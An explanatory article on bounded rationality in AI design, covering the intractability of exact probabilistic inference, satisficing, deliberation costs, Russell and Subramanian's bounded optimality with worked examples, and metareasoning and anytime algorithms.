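# Bounded rationality and approximate reasoning in the design of general intelligence

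## Exact reasoning and why it costs too much

Bounded rationality is the idea that any standard for good reasoning has to take account of the reasoner's limited time, memory and information. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) traces the term to a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. The idea matters for designing a general intelligence, a machine able to learn and act competently across many kinds of problem, because the classical theories of correct reasoning set no limit on how much a reasoner computes. Following those theories exactly requires exact inference, which means computing precisely what follows from a body of knowledge, either as a probability or as a logical consequence. On some problems with only a few hundred variables, every known method of exact inference takes more steps than any hardware could carry out. Designers therefore turn to approximate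 reasoning, which estimates the right answer with less computation, but they disagree about how to develop it. Some start from logic or probability theory and look for ways to reduce the computation. Others doubt that anyone can derive an intelligent system this way and expect to find one by experiment.

### Three standards of correct reasoning

The oldest standard is logical deduction. A reasoner who accepts that the road is wet whenever it rains, and that it is raining, must accept that the road is wet. Logicians ask that beliefs be consistent and inferences sound, so that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Sometimes they also ask for completeness, the ability to reach every conclusion that follows. These requirements don't identify which conclusions are worth reaching. Doyle sums up the only guidance that pure logic seems to offer as "If it's sound, do it!", but "It is raining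 or Paris is in France" follows soundly from "it is raining", as do endless others like it.

Bayes' rule covers beliefs that fall short of certainty. It gives the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis H once the reasoner has taken evidence E into account (the upright bar means "given"):

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In a teaching example from Ordyniak's *Bayesian Networks*, 20% of people smoke, and bronchitis affects 25% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Smokers with bronchitis then make up 5% of the population, and non-smokers with bronchitis make up 4%. A reasoner who learns that someone has bronchitis should therefore raise the probability that this person smokes from 20% to 5/9, or about 56%.

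Expected utility extends the scheme to action. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action A is the average over its possible outcomes S, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(S)

In Doyle's example, an action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, so the agent should prefer it to a guaranteed 6.5. The rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility. Doyle stresses that an agent can reach this choice by any method. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion, for example, may choose rationally with hardly any calculation. But a general-purpose machine will often meet situations for which nobody has supplied such a shortcut, and it must then work out what to do itself.

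### Storing beliefs in a Bayesian network

To apply Bayes' rule to many variables at once, a reasoner needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values. The direct way to store one is in a table, which has 2^n entries for n yes-or-no variables. Only 2^n − 1 of these entries are independent, because they must all sum to 1 (Mukund 2023, *Lecture 21*). Thirty variables give 2^30 entries, or 1,073,741,824. A laptop could hold that many numbers, but estimating each of them from data would be harder. Adding thirty more variables would multiply the size of the table by another 1.07 billion.

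In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a more compact format called the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, without forming a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. For each variable, the network stores a table of its probability under every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 2^3 = 8 numbers, so a network of thirty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, needs at most 240.

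Ordyniak's example is a network of this kind. Smoking influences bronchitis and lung cancer, both of which influence fatigue, and cancer also influences the result of an X-ray. The five tables hold 11 numbers, while the full joint distribution needs 31. The probability that a person smokes, has bronchitis and fatigue, and has neither cancer nor a positive X-ray is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.997 × 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.5%.

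That calculation was easy because it fixed the value of every variable. Most questions leave some variables unspecified. For example, no table lists how common fatigue is in the whole population. The obvious way to find out is to add up 16 products, one for each combination of values of the other four variables. In a thirty-variable network, the same method needs 2^29 products, about 537 million.

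A better method, variable elimination, removes the open variables one at a time. *Solving #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search* (Bacchus, Dalmao and Pitassi, 2014) describes it as the core of many leading exact algorithms. In the smoking network, the X-ray drops out at once because its two probabilities sum to 1 whatever the patient's condition. Summing over smoking leaves a table of four numbers for bronchitis and cancer, and combining these with the fatigue table gives about 5.5%. No intermediate table has more than eight entries.

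### A logical puzzle inside a network

In larger networks the intermediate tables can themselves grow exponentially. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, showed that the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than from a particular algorithm. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, this is because a network can encode any instance of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

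Suppose a formula has three variables and three clauses that must all hold: "a or b", "not a or c", and "not b or not c". Two of the eight possible assignments satisfy all three. In one, a and c are true and b is false. In the other, b alone is true.

The corresponding network has a node for each variable, with no parents and a probability of one half. Each clause also gets a node, whose parents are the variables in that clause. This node is true with probability 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise. A final node is true exactly when all the clause nodes are. The three variables have eight equally likely assignments, and two of them satisfy every clause, so the final node is true with probability 2/8. Adding the clauses "not a or b" and "a or not b" forces a and b to agree. No assignment then satisfies all five clauses, and the probability falls to zero.

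Likewise, for any formula with n variables, the probability that the final node is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Anyone who could quickly compute probabilities in arbitrary networks could therefore quickly settle any satisfiability problem by building the network and checking whether this probability is zero.

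A final node with m clauses as its parents would need a table of 2^m rows, and the translation could then take as much work as the original puzzle. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, avoid this by giving each logical operator its own node, so that a chain of two-input "and" nodes replaces the single final one. If every clause mentions three variables, no node in the network has more than three parents. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 899 nodes and 4,896 stored numbers, while the number of possible assignments is 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30. The limit of three parents, which cut the storage for thirty variables to 240 numbers, does not prevent questions about the network from being hard.

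### Searching and counting

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Satisfiability belongs to NP because a computer can quickly check whether a given assignment works. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The Cook–Levin theorem, which *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) attributes to a 1971 paper by Stephen Cook, establishes that satisfiability is NP-complete. Cooper's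 encoding translates satisfiability into inference in Bayesian networks, so exact inference in these networks is NP-hard too.

Deduction is at least as hard as testing satisfiability. A conclusion follows from a set of statements exactly when the statements and the denial of the conclusion are jointly unsatisfiable, so a fast general test for logical consequence would also be a fast test for satisfiability. A reasoner who runs out of time is left unsure about something that its own knowledge already settles, and Bayes' rule does not account for this kind of uncertainty.

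Computing an exact probability takes more than a search for one assignment that works. To report that the final node has probability 2/8, a reasoner must count all such assignments. Problems of this kind belong to #P (read "sharp P"), the class of counting versions of problems in NP. In *Lecture notes*, Kwisthout and de Campos use the coin construction to prove that exact inference is #P-hard. Conversely, they show that any probability in a network is a count of this kind after a simple rescaling.

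Counting the solutions to a logical formula can be hard even when finding one is easy. A formula without any "not" in it can always be satisfied by setting every variable to true, but Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting its satisfying assignments is intractable. The same is true of Horn formulas, which consist of simple if-then rules and whose satisfiability a computer can test in linear time. An expert system built from such rules can therefore make deductions quickly but become impractically slow once its designers attach probabilities to the facts. Roth proved that even estimating the count is intractable for most of these formulas, so approximation doesn't automatically solve the problem.

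Choosing the best explanation adds a further difficulty. When a machine breaks down, an engineer wants the most probable joint state of its components, given a few symptoms and with many other variables unobserved. Park and Darwiche show that this requires a search through exponentially many explanations, and that scoring even one of them is a counting problem. Planning by expected utility is hard in a similar way. With ten steps and ten options at each step, there are 10^10 possible plans, and each requires its own probabilities.

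### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All of these results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every instance of it, assuming that P and NP differ, but any particular network may still be easy. For example, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that inference takes polynomial time in networks where at most one path joins any two variables and no variable has many parents.

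The general measure is treewidth. Eliminating the variables in a given order produces a series of intermediate tables. For yes-or-no variables, the width of that order is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries in the largest table, minus 1. Treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves. It is 2 for the smoking network, whose largest table had eight entries. The running time of the standard algorithms is exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the number of variables, so a network with thousands of variables can be easy if its connections are sparse in a way that keeps the treewidth small. Kwisthout and colleagues also argue that, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time when the treewidth is unbounded. More than a decade later, *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*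 (2022) still describes treewidth as a determining factor in how much computation exact algorithms need.

Park and Darwiche measured how much harder exact reasoning over a network becomes when the question changes. They generated 100 random networks, each with 100 variables. For computing an ordinary probability, they found widths of 11 to 18, so tables had at most about half a million entries. For finding the most probable joint state of 25 of the variables, the widths rose to between 22 and 34. At width 34, a single table has about 34 billion entries, which they judged well beyond the computers of the time.

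Practical solvers, however, often do much better than their worst-case guarantees. Bacchus and colleagues prove that a backtracking search which stores and reuses partial results matches the best known worst-case bounds and is exponentially faster than older exact methods on some families of problems. They also cite a series of working programs built on the idea. How much this reassures a designer depends on the application. Someone building a diagnostic tool can choose which variables to include and keep the treewidth low, but a general agent has no such control over its problems, and there is no agreed description of a typical problem for it. If the assumption behind the hardness theorems is right, they rule out a design that always gives exact answers quickly, but they do not show that a general agent will usually get stuck.

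### Expensive, intractable and uncomputable

If the number of steps in a computation grows as the cube of the input size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, so more time or money will eventually solve the problem. But if the computation must check every assignment of a set of yes-or-no variables, the faster machine can handle only ten more variables in the same time. At a billion assignments per second, checking thirty variables takes about one second, and checking sixty takes more than 36 years.

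A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but the worst-case running time of every possible method grows faster than any polynomial. Exact inference is believed to be intractable, but this has not been proved. Cooper and his successors showed that a fast general algorithm for inference would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most specialists expect that no such algorithms exist because they expect P to differ from NP, but nobody has proved that it does. Kwisthout and de Campos call this arguably the most important open question in computer science. Even if P differs from NP, there could be inference methods that are slower than any polynomial yet much faster than trying every case. If P equals NP, satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time, but no known argument shows that the same would hold for counting.

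Uncomputable problems are those that no program can solve in every case, however long it runs. The proofs that such problems exist rest on no unproven assumption. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved uncomputable in 1936. Deduction in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the true-or-false formulas above, is also uncomputable. A program can search through all possible proofs and will find one if the conclusion follows, but if it doesn't follow, the search may go on forever, and no general method can tell in advance which will happen. Ideal agents that weigh every computable hypothesis about the world, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, are uncomputable too, so even a faster computer could not run them exactly.

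## Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Since no known machine can always give exact answers quickly, a designer needs a standard that a limited machine can meet. The standard must account for time as well as accuracy, because a machine can usually get closer to the exact answer by taking longer, but the harm from the delay may outweigh the benefit of the better answer. The main proposals differ in whether they apply the standard to each action, to the reasoning that leads up to an action, or to the whole program that does the reasoning.

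### Satisficing

In his 1955 paper, Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one that has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. One of his examples was chess, where the textbook procedure for finding the best move would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. Doyle dates the term "bounded rationality" to 1955, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates it to 1957.

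Simon's alternative to maximizing was satisficing, which means considering options until one meets a preset threshold, called the aspiration level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates this with the search for an apartment. Someone who wants the best one has to score every apartment on the market for cost, size and location, and work out, for example, how likely apartment B is to still be available if the landlord of apartment A turns down their offer. A satisficer only has to compare each apartment with the threshold, and can forget the ones already rejected.

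This saves computation only if the threshold is sensible. A car buyer with a very low threshold will take the first car on the lot, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that working out the right level may be as hard as finding the best option. The threshold is easy to set in some applications. For example, machine-learning engineers may look for the most accurate classifier that meets fixed limits on running time and false alarms. But a designer of a general agent also has to decide whether the agent should satisfice at all, and Simon's work offered no general way to compare a satisficing program with one built on another principle.

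### The cost of deliberation

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose an agent can take an action worth 6.5 now, or spend ten minutes finding one worth 6.8. If the delay reduces the second action's value by 0.5, that action is worth only 6.3, so a type II rational agent takes the first action immediately.

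But the agent has to know what the ten minutes would achieve before spending them. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the resulting regress using the economist John Conlisk's notation. Instead of solving a problem P, the agent solves a larger problem F(P), which takes into account the resources used in thinking about P. But thinking about F(P) uses resources too, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on without end. Almost everyone who accounts for the resources used in deliberation stops at F(P) and assumes it is close enough.

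### Four standards for a chess program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) set out four standards that a theory of artificial intelligence might adopt, and used chess to show how they differ.

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given what it has observed so far. It doesn't have to know everything, but it must choose without delay. In a tournament, such a player would always make the move with the best expected result against its opponents, taking the clock into account. No real program can do this, because choosing a move requires computation, which takes time.

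Most theoretical work in AI had adopted calculative rationality as its standard. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that was rational when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian say that it may take 10^50 times too long. At three minutes per move, that is about 6 × 10^44 years. The program would lose on time without making a move, even though it might be provably correct.

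Metalevel rationality is their interpretation of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a computation and the resulting action. A metalevel-rational chess program with a time limit for each move would examine exactly the lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find in that time. Selecting those lines perfectly is often harder than selecting the move. Chess programs use simple rules to decide how far to look ahead, and these work well in practice, but there is no reason to think they are optimal.

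A bounded-optimal agent behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. The designer chooses one program for all the decisions the agent will face, and judges it by its overall performance. Bounded optimality and metalevel rationality coincide for an agent that makes only one decision in one situation. When an agent makes many decisions, a bounded-optimal program may make some poor ones because avoiding them would take time that it can use better elsewhere.

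### From actions to programs

The formal definition treats an agent as a machine M running a program l. The agent receives observations from its environment and acts on them, which produces a history of events, and the designer's utility function gives that history a score. Designers don't usually know exactly which environment their agent will face, so they specify a set E of environments (not to be confused with the evidence E in Bayes' rule) and give each environment e in it a probability p(e). The value of the program is its average score:

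V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × V(l, M, e)

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among all those that M can run, a set written L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

Here "argmax" means the program that gives the greatest value. The formula needs no separate term for running time because the environment keeps changing while the program computes, so any harm from the delay shows up in the history and lowers the score. The utility function is the designer's measure of success, and the program need not contain it or calculate an expected utility.

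Perfect rationality has a similar definition, but the maximum is over all agent functions, meaning all mappings from observations to actions. Many of these mappings are impossible for M to produce. Russell and Subramanian call a mapping feasible if some program on M generates each action at the right moment. This condition is stricter than computability, which only requires the answer to arrive eventually. The best chess-playing mapping is almost certainly not feasible on a personal computer.

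Restricting the choice to programs makes the standard attainable by definition. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest value. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits. This allows 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Comparatively few of these play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which.

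More than twenty years later, Russell still defended this argument in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) and put it more strongly. He claimed that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because there is no answer to the question of what to do when one can't calculate what to do. In his view, the designer can only ask which configuration of the system would do best on average over the decisions it will face.

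In game theory, analyzing programs instead of actions can change the conclusion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computation play a known, fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about players that are finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. If this number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which the players mostly cooperate.

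### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian analyse a very simple agent to show that designers can sometimes identify a bounded-optimal program. The agent has several rules for making the same decision. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation. A program is a list of rules to run in order. At the deadline, the agent follows the highest-quality recommendation it has obtained, or receives no reward if no rule has finished.

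In their example, r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the agent runs all three in order, it finishes r1 after 2 seconds and r2 after 7, but r3 would not finish until 14. With probability 0.5, the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when the agent has only r1's answer. With probability 0.3, it falls after 7 seconds, when the agent also has r2's answer. The value of the program is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

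Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one optimal program runs its rules in order of increasing quality, which leaves seven programs to compare:

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 2, 7 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
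| r2, r3 | 5, 12 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Four programs tie at 0.25, and all of them are bounded-optimal. Running r3 alone gives the best recommendation when it finishes, but the deadline comes first 70% of the time, so its value is only 0.21. Running r1 first adds 0.14 from deadlines between 2 and 9 seconds. But it delays r3 by two seconds, which cuts r3's contribution from 0.21 to 0.07, so the total stays at 0.21.

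If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is always a single rule, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. For a deadline of 6 seconds, that is r2. A single rule is also best when there is no deadline but each second subtracts a fixed amount from the answer's value. If that amount is 0.05, r3 is best, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. Preparing a rough answer before a better one can help only when the agent doesn't know how long it has.

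### The mail sorter

With these three rules, r2 alone does as well as any sequence. Russell and Subramanian found an advantage for sequences when they simulated a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has an answer, the current one goes to a reject bin. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and a wrongly sorted one scores 0, and rejecting a letter is at least as good as sorting it wrongly.

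Russell and Subramanian assumed that a neural network running for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. Forty such networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, can form 2^40 sequences in order of increasing quality, or about 1.1 trillion. To avoid checking them all, they used dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences from the best shorter ones. The number of steps is proportional to the number of networks squared times their total running time, which is about 1.3 million here.

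They compared the optimal sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picked a network that would finish before the next letter arrived in 50% of cases, and the other picked one that would do so in 90%. The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second on the same hardware. When letters came at this rate or more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since a fast network had often produced an answer before the slower ones finished.

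The rules of thumb were less dependable. The 50% rule matched the best single network when the average gap between letters was two seconds or less, but did far worse when it was more than five seconds. The 90% rule did badly at average gaps of up to three seconds but caught up when they exceeded four. Russell and Subramanian attribute this recovery to their accuracy curve, on which all networks that take more than six seconds are almost equally accurate. In another test, they kept the average gap at 20 seconds but made the arrival times less predictable. The sequence performed about as well as before, and its lead over the best single network grew.

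The size of these gains depends on the assumed curve, and real networks might improve differently with time. But the simulation shows that a designer can increase an agent's performance by optimizing how it uses its time, without faster hardware or better components.

### Optimal up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to small details. A minor change to the machine's speed or instruction set can make a different program the best one. Complexity theorists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian do the same with asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is some constant k for which, in all sufficiently complex environments,

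V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′. Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a version of the machine that runs k times faster. In other words, a faster machine is all that l needs to match the worst-case performance of every rival. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

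The looser standard also lets them construct a universal program, which works for any deadline or cost of time. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three rules from the earlier example, it does nothing for the one-second deadline, runs r1 twice, for the two-second and four-second deadlines, and then runs r3. On the original machine it finishes r3 only after 11 seconds, so with a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds its value is 0.16. On a machine four times faster, it has the answer from r1 after half a second and from r3 after 2.75 seconds. Its value is then about 0.55, while the best program on the original machine gets 0.25. A program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would get about 0.58, so in this case the universal program loses little by being general.

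The factor of four follows from doubling the deadlines. Suppose a rival program needs t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs through that one take less than 4t in total. A machine four times faster therefore completes them within t seconds. If the programs in the series are only asymptotically optimal, their constants multiply the factor.

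The universal program also needs a stopping condition, and a signal that the deadline has arrived is enough. If there is no such signal but the designer knows how much delay reduces utility, the designer can supply a target quality, which works like Simon's aspiration level. In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the specially designed programs on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

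### Finding the best program

Bounded optimality moves the burden of being rational from the agent to its designer. A best program always exists, but finding it may be intractable. Das argues that for any reasonably complex problem, the best program will be extremely hard to construct, and the designer may be unable to prove that a given program is the best.

His example is an agent that must predict a yes-or-no outcome 100 times and learns the correct answer after each prediction. Full Bayesian updating would take too much computation. Many learning algorithms are faster, but none is clearly the best across domains, even when the designer knows exactly what resources the agent has. Finding the best sequence of rules can also become hard. Russell and Subramanian report a proof by John Binder about algorithms that can only look up the probability of the deadline at one time after another.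 In the worst case, any such algorithm needs an exponential number of look-ups to find the best sequence.

Das nevertheless thinks bounded optimality is the right goal. The designer has to find a program only once, whereas an agent that optimizes its own deliberation faces a new problem at every decision. If one program outperforms another with the same resources and the same assumptions about the environment, the designer should use the better one. Das therefore recommends giving up the demand for proof and using the best program known so far, as an engineer would. This is reasonable advice, but it weakens the standard, because a designer who has tested ten programs knows which did best but not how much better an untested program might be.

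### Choosing the environments

A program is bounded-optimal only for a given set of environments with given probabilities. If the designer gets these wrong, the program may perform badly. In the three-rule example, running r2 alone is optimal when the deadline falls between 0 and 10 seconds. If the deadline is instead uniform over 0 to 20 seconds, r2 has a value of 0.375 and r3 a value of 0.455. Running r2 and then r3 is optimal in both cases, so it is more robust than running r2 alone, but a designer who considers only the shorter range of deadlines has no reason to prefer it.

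Das raises the same concern about the designer's prior beliefs and proposes testing agents on problems as realistic as possible, ideally the ones they would face once deployed. This works best when the agent has a fairly narrow job. An agent that manages someone's finances mostly has to trade securities, maintain bank accounts and pay a mortgage, and its designer can collect examples of each. An agent for general use might have to hold a conversation, order food and buy a plane ticket, all with the same limited resources. Das notes that the best program for the whole range may not be the best for any single task. The design then depends on how often each task will come up and how much it matters, and there are no agreed figures for a general agent.

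Asymptotic bounded optimality only reduces the problem. Its worst-case version uses no probabilities, but the designer still has to specify which environments to consider, and a program that protects against the worst of them may do poorly in ordinary ones. The universal program works under any deadline, but only for a decision whose rules and rewards the designer has already specified. Pei Wang's rival standard is based on the premise that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources for the problems it meets.

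### From a definition to a design

The definition also gives no method for building the program it identifies. Russell and Subramanian respond with a procedure in which the designer specifies the environments, the utility function and the class of machines, proposes a way of constructing programs, and proves that the construction yields the best one. They followed these steps for the sequences of rules. Russell defended the same strategy in 2017, arguing that researchers can make progress by first solving the problem exactly for very restricted machines and environments.

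An agent can learn some of what its designer doesn't know. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that learns its rules, and estimates of their quality, from experience. Suppose each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the true figure. The resulting program's value is then at most ε + 2ε_q below the optimum. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The bound holds with a probability that depends on the amount of training data.

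These results assume that each decision is a separate episode with no effect on later ones, that the same kinds of episode keep recurring, and that the designer knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines. None of these conditions would hold for a general agent. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they have built only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve in a larger space of programs. They also leave open how the concept applies to an agent that learns while it acts. Such an agent may have to keep rewriting itself if its memory is too small to hold one program that works well throughout its life.

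Cognitive scientists use bounded optimality to explain existing minds. They make assumptions about the limits of human cognition, work out what the best program under those limits would do, and compare that with how people behave. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) present such a framework, related to resource-rational analysis, in *Computational Rationality*. Russell says that many researchers now see apparent human irrationality as the product of a program well suited to the brain's limitations, though he adds that showing this requires making enough assumptions. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) disputes the assumption that the limits are fixed. It proposes that cognition can change some of its own limits, which would make them part of what the agent optimizes. M in the formal definition would then no longer be entirely fixed.

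Bounded optimality places no restriction on how the best program works. That program might derive its actions from logic or probability, or consist of learned rules that nobody can interpret, like the networks in the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that the simple designs which meet the calculative standard are not good starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones. They expected the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane" and thought learning would play a large part in discovering them.

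## Deciding how long to think

A designer who adopts bounded optimality still has to settle how the program will divide its time between thinking and acting. One option is metareasoning, in which the program reasons as it runs about which computations to perform and when to stop. Metareasoning treats each computation as an action whose benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. Because thinking affects the outside world only by using up time, its benefit comes entirely from the chance that it will lead to a better choice.

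### The value of one more check

Let Q(a) be the agent's current estimate of the expected utility of action a, and let Q_c(a) be the estimate it would have after a computation c. The value of the computation is

VOC(c) = E[max Q_c(a)] − max Q(a) − cost(c)

Each maximum is over the available actions, and E is the average over the results that c might produce.

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which is certain to yield a utility of 6, and action B, which is equally likely to yield 10 or 0. B's expected utility is 5, so an agent that stops thinking now should take A. It could instead run a simulation that correctly predicts B's outcome 80% of the time. Half the time the simulation will predict 10, which raises B's expected utility to 8, so the agent switches to B. Otherwise it stays with A. The average result is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, which is 1 better than acting at once, so the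 simulation is worth running if doing so reduces utility by less than 1.

If each check lowers the payoff by 0.6, the first has a net value of 0.4. After a favourable verdict, a second independent check would improve the choice by only 0.32, because the agent already plans to take B and probably still would. After an unfavourable verdict, a second check cannot improve the choice, because even a favourable result would only bring the probability that B is good back to one half, where A is still better. In both cases the agent should act after the first check.

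Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this kind of calculation to game-playing programs, where a computation means looking one move further along some line of play. They used statistics from earlier searches to estimate how much such a step tends to change the program's evaluation of a move. Say the best move so far has a value of 5 and the runner-up 4.5. If a further step has a 20% chance of raising the runner-up to 6, it is worth 0.2 × (6 − 5) = 0.2, before subtracting for the time it takes. A step that could raise a third move from 1 to 3 at most is worth nothing, because the program would still choose the same move. Their program for the board game Othello beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function while examining fewer positions.

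### When to interrupt

The decision is simpler if the agent runs a single procedure and only has to choose when to stop it. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment with an answer ready, and its answers improve the longer it runs. For example, a chess program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three can always play the move found by the last search it completed. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 in work on planning under time pressure, and Eric Horvitz developed similar ideas for probabilistic reasoning at about the same time.

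A performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. An agent that knows the profile should stop when the expected gain from more computation is smaller than the loss from delay. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and the probability of having one after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.9t), the curve from Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting simulation. If each second of delay subtracts 0.1 from the answer's value, the agent should stop after about 2.4 seconds, with an 89% chance of being correct. If each second subtracts 0.01, it should stop after about 5 seconds, with a 99% chance. If each second subtracts 0.9 or more, it should not start.

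The profile is an average over many problems, and the problem at hand may be easier or harder than most. An agent can adjust by monitoring its own progress, but monitoring takes time as well.

### The regress and four ways to stop it

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the regress that Conlisk described applies directly to metareasoning. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) add in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that each higher-level problem is typically harder than the one below, and conclude that no agent can take full account of its own resources for deliberation. They accept metareasoning as a technique but not as a formal definition of bounded rationality.

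In practice, designers stop the regress by having the agent follow a rule without reasoning about it. The simplest is a rule the designer fixes in advance, such as "search eight moves ahead if at least a minute remains". The agent then only has to check the clock, but the rule may suit some problems badly.

An agent can also learn its rule. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, describes a model that chooses among several strategies for a problem. The best strategy h maximizes

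E[R | problem, h] − γ × E[T | problem, h]

where R is the reward, T is the running time and γ is the value of a unit of time. The model doesn't calculate these averages for each new problem. It predicts them from a weighted sum of the problem's features, and adjusts the weights after each attempt, so that choosing a strategy takes very little computation. Lieder reports that it was the only model tested that accounted for how people chose among methods in a sorting task, and that it outperformed the best existing methods for selecting algorithms automatically. But its predictions depend on past experience, so it may choose badly on an unfamiliar problem.

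Russell and Wefald's solution was one-step lookahead, which values each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This avoids planning whole sequences of computations, but it can make the agent stop too early. Suppose the agent in the first example has received an unfavourable verdict on B, and each further check now reduces utility by only 0.1. One more check can't change the decision, so one-step lookahead values it at −0.1 and the agent acts. But two favourable verdicts in a row (probability 0.16) would raise B's expected utility to 8 and gain the agent 2. An agent that runs one check and continues only if the verdict is favourable gains 0.32 on average from better decisions and loses 0.13 on average to the checks. Looking further ahead would reveal this, but it takes more computation because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Lieder's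 later work treats the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem and uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, to find good policies for it.

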